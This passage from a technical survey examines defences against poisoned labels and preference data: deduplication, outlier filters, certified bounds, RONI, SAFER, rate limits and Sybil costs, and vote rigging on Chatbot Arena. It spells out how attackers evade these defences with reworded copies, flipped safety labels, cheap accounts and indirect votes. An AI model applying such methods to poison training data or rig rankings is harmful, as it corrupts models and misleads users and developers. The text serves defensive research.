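Both rules limit how far a very large attack can push the model, but they also weaken the honest majority before any attack begins. The logarithm doesn't change the number of false labels needed for a tie, since equal counts get equal weights. The cap makes a tie much easier because it cuts the 90 "spam" labels to 20, so ten false labels are enough to match them.

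A better option is to preserve the proportions of the labels and reduce only their total weight. The 100 honest labels would have a combined weight of 5.6, with 90% of it on "spam." Adding 800 false labels would raise the combined weight only to 7.8, but 90% of it would then be on "not spam." This does not protect the attacked email, but it limits the damage to other emails that share its words or sender. A drawback is that a campaign with a million honest reports counts only about fifteen times as much as an email with one.

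Weights that grow slowly with the number of copies still depend on the program finding those copies. Under the logarithmic rule, eighty matched copies of a label have a total weight of 5.4. If the attacker rewords each copy so that the program finds no match, their total weight is 80.

*SoftDedup* (2024) reweights language-model data to speed up pretraining. Nobody appears to have tested a logarithmic count of copies as a defence against poisoned labels.

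### How much altered copies still count

Most of the evidence on deduplication comes from studies of the text used to pretrain language models. These studies measure memorisation, a model's tendency to retain particular passages, not whether the model learns a false label. But they do show how much influence remains after common filters remove the obvious copies.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 dataset and on deduplicated versions of it, then generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. They counted a token (a word or part of a word) as memorised if it was part of a 50-token run copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the original dataset produced 1.93% memorised tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash reduced this to 0.19%, and removing repeated runs of at least 50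 tokens reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original dataset, or better.

Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens and found no false positives, but set the limit at 50 to be safe. The rule therefore can't find copies of inputs shorter than 50 tokens, even when they are identical. In a collection of single news sentences, 90% of the examples were that short. Many chatbot prompts and comments would be too.

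Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages of deduplication, but said they had not investigated its negative consequences, such as the possible loss of attributions when repeated text is removed. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on these deduplicated datasets memorised less. It also argued that deduplication of very large datasets is bound to miss some copies, partly because there are several valid definitions of a duplicate.

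In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation. They generated passages of 100 tokens and inserted one exact and nine altered copies of each into a collection of books. They continued training existing language models on the books, then tested how well they could tell from each model's predictions which passages it had seen. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

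| Change to the passage | Effect compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs put in reverse order | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The ranges cover four models with one to three billion parameters, and the single figures are for one of these, GPT-Neo 1.3B. If the effect stayed the same for larger numbers of copies, 200 versions with a tenth of their tokens replaced would have as much effect as 120 to 130 exact copies. Searching for identical text would not remove any of the 200 altered versions.

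The 50-token rule is also easy to evade. An attacker who changes two well-placed tokens in a 100-token passage leaves no unchanged run longer than 33 tokens. Shilov and colleagues found that passages with so few changes have almost as much effect as exact copies.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed documents with a Jaccard index above 0.8. They chose 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits. They estimated that applying the 50-token rule would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. These counts are scaled up from a scan of 5% of the data. The passages were chosen because they were common, so a typical sentence would have far fewer altered versions. A stricter 20-token rule would remove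 more, but the researchers expect it to also discard valuable text.

Paraphrases had less effect, and most of that effect seems to come from the words they kept from the original passage. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 73 tokens with the original, compared with 37 for Llama-3-8B's. Shilov and colleagues therefore suggest that removing more texts with similar wording might improve training more than removing texts with similar meaning.

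This advice may not apply to poisoning, because an attacker usually wants the model to learn a label or a claim, not to remember a passage word for word. In Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice attack, paraphrases worked better than exact copies. Larger models may also respond more to shared meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning increasingly produce the same gradients. Shilov and colleagues say their results might differ for larger models trained from scratch. A similarity threshold that suits a small spam filter could therefore be too strict for a large language model.

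Shilov and colleagues also point out that an attacker could use altered copies to make a model memorise misinformation or biased opinions despite deduplication, but they didn't test such an attack.

### Tests against poisoning

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of deduplication against poisoned ratings or preference data. Researchers have concentrated on other defences. *SAFER* (2025) describes recent methods for cleaning preference data as filters based on heuristics or on several models' judgements. The overview in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers training methods designed to withstand attacks, random errors or changes in the data. Neither summary includes deduplication. Deduplication would not stop an attacker who reverses the labels on distinct pairs, because there would be no copies to merge.

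The closest test comes from *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which attacked systems that look up images and text in a database before answering a question. The defence computed SHA-256 hashes of the images and deleted duplicates. One attack used newly generated images with small alterations, and it succeeded for 94% of the questions in one dataset and 88% in another, with or without the defence. Another attack reused the image from the user's question, which creates duplicates that hashing can find. The test involved no retraining, so it confirms the weakness of exact matching but can't show how near-copies affect training.

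Hillel and colleagues' attack on chatbot ratings would be a natural first case for deduplication, because it repeats so few claims that merging near-copies could greatly reduce the number of separate examples. An attacker could respond by having a language model reword the prompts and claims, at very little cost.

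## Filters that look for abnormal examples

Reworded poisoned examples get past deduplication but may still look unlike honest ones. In data sanitisation, the developer scores every training example for abnormality, drops the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters and designed attacks to get past all of them. Their attacks rely on copying poisoned examples, which lowers the examples' abnormality scores on several of the filters.

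### Five measures of abnormality

The filters treat each example as a point whose coordinates are its features, such as the number of times each word appears in an email.

| Filter | Abnormality score |
|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Distance from the example to the average of all examples with the same label |
| Distance along the line between centres | The same distance, measured only in the direction that separates the two class averages |
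| Training loss | Loss on the example, for a model trained on the whole unfiltered set |
| Low-rank structure | Size of the part of the example that the data's main directions can't reproduce |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth nearest example |

Measuring along the line between the centres ignores oddities that have little to do with the verdict, such as an unusual email signature. The low-rank filter finds the smallest set of directions that reproduces all but about 5% of the data, measured by squared size. The part of an email that these directions fail to reproduce is larger when the email combines words in unusual ways.

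Koh and colleagues set each filter to drop the 5% of examples with the highest scores in each class, so it drops 5% even when there has been no attack. In a training set of a million labelled examples, that is 50,000. If the poisoned examples stay under the cut-off, all 50,000 come from honest contributors. These contributors are likely to be unusual, such as people who write in a language that is rare among users.

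The developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so the averages, directions and neighbours all come from a mix of clean and poisoned data. The poisoned examples therefore affect what counts as normal.

### Copies make each other look normal

A single poisoned email far from all other mail gets a high score from the neighbour filter. But if the attacker sends six copies of it, each copy has five others at distance zero. The distance to its fifth neighbour is therefore zero, the lowest possible score, so the filter will drop honest emails before it drops any of the copies.

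Copies also affect the low-rank filter, because enough of them can pull one of the main directions toward themselves. The loss filter has a similar weakness, since a model trained on many copies learns to fit them. In the earlier example of an email with 90 honest "spam" labels and 10 "not spam" labels, false copies change the loss on each label as follows:

| False "not spam" copies | Probability of spam | Loss on each "not spam" label | Loss on each "spam" label |
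|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 170 | 33% | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 800 | 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

With ten false copies, the loss filter still flags the false labels. With more than 80, the correct "spam" labels have the higher loss, so the filter is more likely to drop those instead, which helps the attacker. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker might get a filter to throw out good data in this way, but they did not use this method in their attacks.

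The two filters based on class centres are harder to influence. If the classes are equal in size and the attacker puts all the poisoned examples in one of them, poisoned examples equal to 3% of the honest data make up about 6% of that class. If they all sit 10 units from the class's centre, they move the centre by only 0.57 units. An attacker therefore has to accept these filters' limits and search for the most harmful points within them.

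### Removing copies before the neighbour test

If the developer removes exact copies first, the neighbour test works again. The forty copies become one point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is a distant honest email, so the filter drops it. If the neighbour test runs first, all forty copies pass, and deduplication then leaves one in the training set.

Removing copies first can discard honest users' reports. A million reports of a new spam message also become one isolated point, and the filter may drop this only remaining record of the campaign. Keeping one label per account preserves the reports but also restores the identical points at distance zero. The developer could instead measure the distance to the fifth-nearest *different* text, regardless of how many accounts sent each one. But a campaign that used a single text would still look isolated, and the filter would remove all million reports.

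Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and still keep the group tight, so removing exact duplicates misses these near-copies. Take emails of 100 different words, each used once. If the attacker swaps one word in each near-copy, using a different swap every time, any two near-copies are 2 units apart, while two honest emails that share half their words are 10 units apart. The near-copies therefore still look like the most normal emails in the set. Shuffling the words in each copy also defeats exact matching, and it keeps the distance between copies at zero.

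Merging near-copies doesn't stop the attack either. Suppose the developer merges examples until no two are within a distance r of each other, and the neighbour test then accepts an example only if five others lie within a distance t. Honest examples can pass only if t is larger than r. But then an attacker can place six near-copies at distances between r and t from one another, and they will survive the merging and pass the neighbour test. There is room to do this because six equally spaced points need only five dimensions, and word-count data has thousands.

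Another fix is to measure an example's distance only to examples the developer trusts. Koh and colleagues describe one such filter, by Paudice and colleagues, also from 2018. Copies then no longer count as each other's neighbours, however the attacker words them. But legitimate examples unlike anything in the trusted set also look abnormal.

### Two points can do the work of many

Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can concentrate all the poison in a few places without weakening the attack on two common classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine. By repeating just two distinct points, one per class, the attacker can produce any model that a spread-out set of poisoned examples could produce, without using more poisoned examples in total.

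A support vector machine, like a logistic model, adds up weighted features. Its loss on an example is

max(0, 1 − y × s)

Here y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and s is the weighted sum of the example's features. The loss is zero when the example is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Otherwise it grows linearly with the shortfall from that margin.

The proof uses the condition from the earlier calculations that all the slopes sum to zero at the lowest point of the training loss. The poisoned examples influence the final model only through the sum of their slopes, so any other set with the same sum produces the same model.

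For a support vector machine, an example with zero loss adds nothing to the slope, so the attacker can leave it out. An example x with label y and a positive loss adds −y × x. If m such examples have the same label, they add −y × m times their average, exactly as m copies of the average would. For instance, three such emails with counts of (6, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) for two words have the same effect as three copies of an email with counts of (3, 2).

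The average must also pass the filter. It does if the filter accepts a convex region, such as a ball around a class centre, because a convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The average still has a positive loss, because its weighted sum is the average of the sums for the inputs being averaged and so falls short of the margin.

In logistic regression, the slope also depends on the model's error on each example, so the proof uses an average that gives more weight to the worst-fitted examples. The required number of copies may then be a fraction, but it never exceeds the original number.

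The theorem assumes the filter's accepted region is fixed, although a real filter recalculates it from the new data. Koh and colleagues expect this recalculation to usually favour the concentrated attack. The neighbour filter's accepted region isn't convex, but identical points still pass it. For a support vector machine with ten classes, the number of distinct points rises to 90. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

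Real word counts must also be whole numbers, and an average usually isn't one. Koh and colleagues rounded each count up or down at random. This scattered the points, so they repeated each rounded point two or three times to keep them close together.

### What 3% of the data did

Koh and colleagues ran each attack against every filter separately and judged it by the filter that limited it most. The table gives the test error for their best attack on each dataset. They trained support vector machines throughout.

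| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7, handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

On the Enron data, 3% is about 124 emails. The neighbour and low-rank filters added nothing to the defence. The limit on distance from the class centre mattered most, because without it an attacker can place points arbitrarily far away.

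The most effective attack on both text datasets first chooses decoy parameters, a set of model weights that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. It then looks for examples that the current model gets badly wrong and the decoy model gets right. Adding these examples to the training data pulls the model toward the decoy. The model already fits the poisoned examples by the time the loss filter scores them, so they no longer stand out. A faster method also starts from decoy parameters but solves directly for the two points that would produce them. It took 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the Enron error to 17%.

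Adding 3% more data, all of it poisoned, can raise error by 21 percentage points because practical training methods minimise a loss that grows with the size of a mistake. One example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can therefore outweigh many that the model narrowly gets right. If training could minimise the number of mistakes instead, the same amount of poison could add only about 3 points of error, at least on the training data. Koh and colleagues suggest limiting the loss on any single example, though this makes training harder and could let an attacker steer it to a poor solution.

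The simulated attacker in these experiments knew all the clean data, the test set and the training method, including the strength of regularisation. Koh and colleagues defend this as a sensible worst case, but a spammer reporting emails to a large provider knows far less. When they changed the training algorithm or the loss function without adapting the attacks, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, although the other four filters still failed. The poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not form a sentence, so a human reader could have noticed them.

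Simpler attacks did worse. None of the earlier methods that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. They also had little success with test examples given the opposite label, the closest of their attacks to users misreporting real mail. But all these experiments tried to raise the average error. Someone who wants one sender's messages delivered doesn't need to raise it, and the copies in the 90 to 10 example could change the verdict on those messages without any optimisation.

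Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, limits how far any one example can move the model, but it had mixed results as a defence when Koh and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold and left the attacks unchanged. With the filter based on distance to the class centre, stronger regularisation generally led to more errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that a tightly restricted model can't fit both the poisoned and the clean examples, so it fits the clean ones less well. Weaker regularisation cut the error from one attack to below 10%, but another still caused 22%. Stronger regularisation could help the loss filter, because some poisoned examples no longer fitted the model well enough to escape it.

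### Guarantees against any attack

Beating a few known attacks doesn't show that a filter will stop the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had therefore calculated limits on the damage from every possible attack that passes a given filter. For a model with parameters θ, they add two quantities:

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × highest loss on any example the filter accepts

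Here ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For a fixed model, the worst attack again consists of copies, all placed at the single point with the highest loss. Training minimizes the total loss, so no attack can push that loss above the lowest value of U. For a support vector machine, this bound also limits the error rate, because each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1.

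The guarantee holds only if the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and if the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. The second condition could be hard to meet, since Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of setting the cut-offs to remove 30% of the data.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" begins with an idealised filter that knows the true class centres. Even with 30% poisoned data, the guaranteed maximum error was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack tried in the paper raised the error above 4% on either. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The paper attributes the difference to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more ways to alter the data without exceeding the filter's limits.

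In practice, a filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets with up to 5% poisoned data. At 30%, the attacker could move the centres, and the error on MNIST-1-7 reached 40%. These guarantees cover only average error, so a spam filter with a guaranteed limit of 7% could still misjudge all of one small company's mail.

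### Testing an example by its effect

A developer can also judge an example by its effect on a model's accuracy rather than by how it looks. In the Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) test, the developer trains one model on a small set of trusted examples and another on the same set plus the example under test. If the second model is clearly less accurate on other trusted examples, the developer rejects the tested example.

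Nelson and colleagues proposed RONI in their work on SpamBayes. They tested 105 emails from dictionary attacks and 120 ordinary spam messages. For each one, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the filter's initial mail, and repeated this five times. Every dictionary email reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack email without flagging any ordinary spam.

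The dictionary emails were easy to detect because each contained tens of thousands of words and was added to a training set of only 20 messages. RONI missed the focused attacks, which target one future message and may not affect how the filter classifies the mail already collected.

Nelson and colleagues tested each email alone, so they didn't measure the combined effect of copies. In the earlier spam example, 13 false "not spam" labels are enough to get a message past a filter that blocks mail rated above 80% spam. One label lowers the rating only from 90% to 89%, so the message stays blocked and accuracy doesn't change. If the developer tests each of the 13 copies separately against the original model, they all pass.

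The developer could instead add each accepted copy to the training set before testing the next. Twelve copies would pass, and the thirteenth would fail because it changes the verdict. The attacker would still have lowered the rating to 80.4%, and the next honest user who made a mistake would have their label rejected.

Testing all 13 copies as a group would expose their joint effect only if the trusted set contains a message they affect. The developer must also know which labels belong together, and the attacker can reword the copies and use extra accounts to split the group into pieces too small for the test to detect. Group testing can also harm honest users. If criminals take over a shop's email account and a thousand customers report its messages as spam, those reports may lower accuracy on the shop's older, legitimate mail, and the test would then reject all thousand.

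Trusted data is also expensive. Koh and colleagues point out that a developer who could collect enough of it wouldn't need outside labels, and they leave open whether a small trusted set is enough. As Nelson and colleagues ran it, RONI needs at least five extra training runs for each example, which is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large language model.

### Cleaning preference data

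*SAFER*, a method from 2025 whose paper was revised in February 2026, looks for bad preference data inside the preference model. Its developers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept 32 features related to safety, such as refusing to give illegal advice. Each pair of answers then gets a score:

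score = safety signal per token in the preferred answer − safety signal per token in the rejected answer

The safety signal is the total activity of features linked to safe answers minus the total for features linked to unsafe ones. A low score suggests that the label marks the less safe answer as preferred, so the developer drops the lowest-scoring pairs and trains a new preference model.

The developers tested this on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets, using Llama models with one and three billion parameters. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% raised the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing pairs at random also changed the smaller model's score by up to about one point, so part of the gain could be noise. Removing up to 10% brought no further improvement. The developers think heavier filtering discards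 rare borderline cases that the model would have learned from. If so, it also discards unusual examples from honest raters.

This experiment cleaned the original datasets, with no poison added. In a separate experiment, the developers used the same score to attack the data, reversing the labels of the pairs that most strongly favoured safety. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Reversing 5% cut it to 71.8, compared with 92.8 when the 5% were chosen at random. General chat scores hardly fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

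The paper doesn't report using the cleaning method on the reversed labels. It might work well on them, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns a high score into an equally low one, so those pairs would be among the first removed. But the developer would have to calculate the scores with a preference model trained on the poisoned data.

*SAFER* also wasn't tested on copies. It scores each pair separately, so it gives 200 identical pairs the same score and mostly keeps or removes them together. That is an advantage over the neighbour test, in which copies make one another look normal. However, its 32 features concern safety, so a false financial headline or a favourable mention of a company could pass however many times someone submitted it.

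## Rate limits and the cost of accounts

A content filter can't detect whether 200 similar ratings came from 200 people or from one. A rate limit caps how many labels one account or network address may submit in a given time, regardless of their content. Its strength depends largely on how much another account costs, and phone verification for one can cost as little as eight US cents.

### The label budget

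Before the next retraining run, an attacker can place at most

labels = accounts × labels per account per day × days

With a cap of five labels a day, 200 accounts can submit 30,000 labels in 30 days. Ten accounts can submit 250 in five days, which is more than the 200 poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main runs. Those runs used small models and simulated feedback. A company may also train on only some of its ratings. If it selects a random tenth, about 25 of the 250 will be used in training.

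The attacker can make up for a lower cap with more accounts or more time. If the cap is cut from five labels a day to one, 250 labels take either 50 accounts for five days or ten accounts for 25 days. The slower attack gives the developer more time to notice it, but ten labels a day stand out less than 250 in one afternoon, so the lower cap does little to hinder a patient attacker.

A different kind of cap allows each account only one label per input, no matter how many days pass, so an attacker needs 80 accounts to put 80 false labels on one email. As with deduplication, the attacker can get around this cap by rewording the email enough that the service treats each version as new.

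### The retraining window and the targeted input

The number of days in the formula depends on how long the developer keeps old labels. If each training run uses only the past week's labels, ten accounts can contribute at most 350. If the developer keeps everything, a single account can contribute 1,825 in a year without exceeding the cap. A daily cap can also be too coarse for a service that retrains every five hours, as Cursor can, because each account can use its whole daily quota on one training run.

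The cap must also suit the amount of honest feedback the targeted input receives. In the earlier spam example, 80 false labels per 100 honest ones brought the model to a 50% chance of calling the email spam. The table applies that ratio to emails with different amounts of honest feedback, assuming a cap of five labels a day and a 30-day window.

| Honest labels on the email | False labels needed | Accounts needed |
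|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 5,334 |

A cap on labels per account makes it much harder to poison the most-reported email but does not protect the least-reported one. A developer who looks only at total traffic would miss this, because five labels from one account seem negligible among a million a day, yet they can outnumber all the honest labels on an obscure sender. The developer therefore has to count labels per input, or per group of similar inputs, over the whole period covered by one training run.

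### Honest users who hit the cap

Rate limits affect the most active honest users first. Suppose 900 honest users submit one label a day and another 100 submit 20 each, for a total of 2,900. A daily cap of five labels per account cuts that total to 1,400, entirely by removing labels from the 100 heavy users. An attacker who already submits five labels a day from each of ten accounts is unaffected, so the attacker's share of all labels doubles from 1.7% to 3.4%.

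Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, suggest basing the cap on the distribution of honest use, for example by setting it at the median. In this example the median is one label a day. That cap reduces the attacker's share to 1%, but it discards about two thirds of the honest labels. The attacker can also recover the old volume by opening 40 more accounts.

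Limits per network address are even less fair. Thousands of people in an office or university may share one address, and therefore one quota, while an attacker can get around the limit by rotating through many addresses.

### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that no system can rule this out without a trusted authority to check identities, except under unrealistic conditions. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator.

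His argument concerns computers that can learn about each other only through messages. To establish that two identities belong to different parties, a computer has to set a task that a single party couldn't manage, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If a cheap phone needs a minute to solve the puzzle, a machine 500 times as fast can claim 500 identities.

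Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once. Otherwise an attacker can register any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another on the same machine. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a system can keep asking participants to prove that they still hold the data it gave them, but this ties up most of every honest participant's storage.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from creating many accounts. If three accounts can admit a fourth, an attacker who holds three can admit any number more. Douceur concluded that large systems can't meet the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous checks across the whole system.

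A spam filter or chatbot has a central operator who could act as the trusted authority, but the operator usually knows users only by what they enter when they sign up. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, it says, this takes a manual or in-person check, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Few people would complete such a check to rate a chatbot's answer.

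### What account checks cost an attacker

Most platforms verify accounts only by texting a one-time code. An attacker can rent a phone number just long enough to receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, presents an index of the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the average price of an account was US$0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.12 for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more because other users can see the phone number, which wouldn't normally be the case on a rating service. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) gives a typical price of under 30 cents, based on a year of data from four sellers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's own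 website gives a price of around 50 cents.

At 8 to 50 cents each, 200 verifications cost $16 to $100. That is at most a third of a cent per label over 30,000 labels, so the difference in price hardly matters. These prices exclude the software and network addresses the attacker also needs.

Requiring accounts to reach a certain age stops someone from registering 200 of them on the day a spam campaign starts. It also excludes honest new users and doesn't stop an attacker from using accounts prepared earlier or bought. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes shops that sell established accounts. One advertised "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Another offered TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. These are sellers' claims, and DomainTools sells security products, but the listings suggest that sellers put a price on trust and verified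 identity.

Requiring payment is a stronger barrier against large attacks. If only subscribers at $20 a month could submit ratings, 200 accounts would cost $4,000 for the month, or 13 cents for each of the 30,000 labels. Like Douceur's storage test, the charge continues for as long as the attacker keeps the account. But the ten accounts that supply 250 labels would cost only $200. The developer would also lose every rating from people who don't pay.

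CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, can put a price on each label instead of each account. Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that automated solving services charge per puzzle, so the attacker's total cost grows with every vote. Honest users have to solve the puzzles too. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a million honest ratings would require nearly 2,800 hours of puzzle solving.

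### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of the cost of false votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry score for each model from these votes.

The result is a ranking fitted to votes, not a trained chatbot, so a false vote can change a model's position but not what any model writes. The vote counts below don't carry over to training, because the ranking needs only one number per model, whereas a preference model has to score texts it has never seen. Data from the site could still affect training, though. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the site shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those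 models.

Random assignment of models to comparisons prevents someone who wants to promote one model from choosing to rate it, a defence that most feedback systems lack. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with 1.67 million past votes on 129 models. If each model is equally likely to appear, a given one takes part in 2 of every 129 comparisons on average. The models' names are also hidden, but the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers from their wording with about 95% accuracy. Their simulated attacker voted for the target whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise abstained.

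| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

In these cases the attacker submitted roughly 60 prompts for every useful vote, so a cap on prompts would restrict the attacker much more than a cap on votes. Models with fewer votes were generally easier to move in the ranking. The paper states that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include exceptions, such as the 1,236 votes needed to lift the fourth-ranked model to third.

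### The price of an attack

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the total cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions (prompts or votes), and m is the number that one account can perform before the site stops it. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up to a whole number. The detector is the program that recognises the target model's answers. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the detector, at up to $440, accounts for almost all of the cost.

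Limiting the number of prompts per account adds little to the cost of an attack. If the limit is 100, the 18,000 prompts needed to move from fifth to fourth place take 180 accounts. Verifying those accounts by phone, at 8 to 50 cents each, costs $14 to $90.

Rejecting repeated prompts looks far more effective. The researchers assume that each new prompt requires about $2.20 of new training data for the detector. The same attack would then cost nearly $40,000, and climbing from fifth place to first would cost more than $450,000.

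That estimate depends on the attacker having to retrain the detector for every prompt. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that this isn't necessary. They trained a single detector to tell 25 models apart, and their attack still worked with prompts the detector hadn't seen. Banning repeated prompts may therefore raise the cost of an attack much less than the $2.20 figure implies. A model's owner wouldn't need a detector, since Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that the owner can compare answers with a log of the model's outputs.

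### Getting around random assignment

Min and colleagues also showed how an attacker can change the target's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it, just as false votes for B over C put B ahead of A in the earlier example.

They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes, first with an attacker who knew which models were being compared. After 20,000 false votes, voting only when the target appeared raised it by an average of four places, while voting on every pair raised it by about ten. Voting on every pair still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared. They conclude that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. In a smaller test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, where the attacker had to guess the models' identities, the better version of the method raised the target by five places on average.

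Min and colleagues then tried three defences:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. An attacker who votes at random in those cases avoids the suspension.
- A statistical test for unusual voters, designed by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, caught random voting and one version of the attack on every pair. When that attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.
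- Discarding votes against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

The last filter works whichever account a vote comes from, but it also discards honest votes. If a model truly wins 70% of its comparisons with another, the 30% of honest votes against it are real information. Once the expected win rate passes the cut-off, the filter removes all of those dissenting votes, so the new votes appear unanimous.

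Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest another way to catch attackers who copy normal voting patterns from the public ranking. The site would add random noise to the scores it publishes, so that anyone copying them would also copy the errors. More noise caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate. The idea also conflicts with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which promised that from July 2025 the site would publish every vote used for the public leaderboard. Anyone with those votes can calculate the true scores.

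### Larger boards and honest-looking votes

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 2,000 false votes moved many models up two or three places in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard.

Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000 votes. Under a cap of five a day, 667 accounts could cast that many in 30 days, and verifying them by phone would cost a few hundred dollars at most. This is an extrapolation, since Fleisig and colleagues didn't test a board of that size or interfere with the live site.

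They also describe an attack in which every vote is honest. The attacker asks questions only in a language or subject where the target model does well, then votes for the better answer. Adding comparisons in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 such prompts changed some models' rankings. The attacker doesn't need to identify any model, and a test for dishonest votes would not detect the attack. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping prompts by topic or language and giving each group equal weight. Against false votes, they suggest verified logins and a limit on how many comparisons a user may view without voting.

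### What the operator has adopted

Chatbot Arena's developers took part in the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who had reported the weakness to them in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding CAPTCHAs and logins when the paper appeared in January 2025. At that point the developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. LMArena's older policy lists Sybil attacks as a concern and mentions plans for statistical methods and optional logins, though an optional login does little to stop an attacker who can vote without one.

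The site's more recent policies cover security in less detail. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes and normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says these adjustments can include showing new and leading models more often. This helps the site rate a new model quickly but also gives an attacker more chances to vote on it while it has few honest votes. The policies don't specify whether voters must log in, how many votes an account may cast, or how many suspicious votes the site removes, so outsiders can't work out what an attack would cost today.

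## Limiting the weight of each contributor

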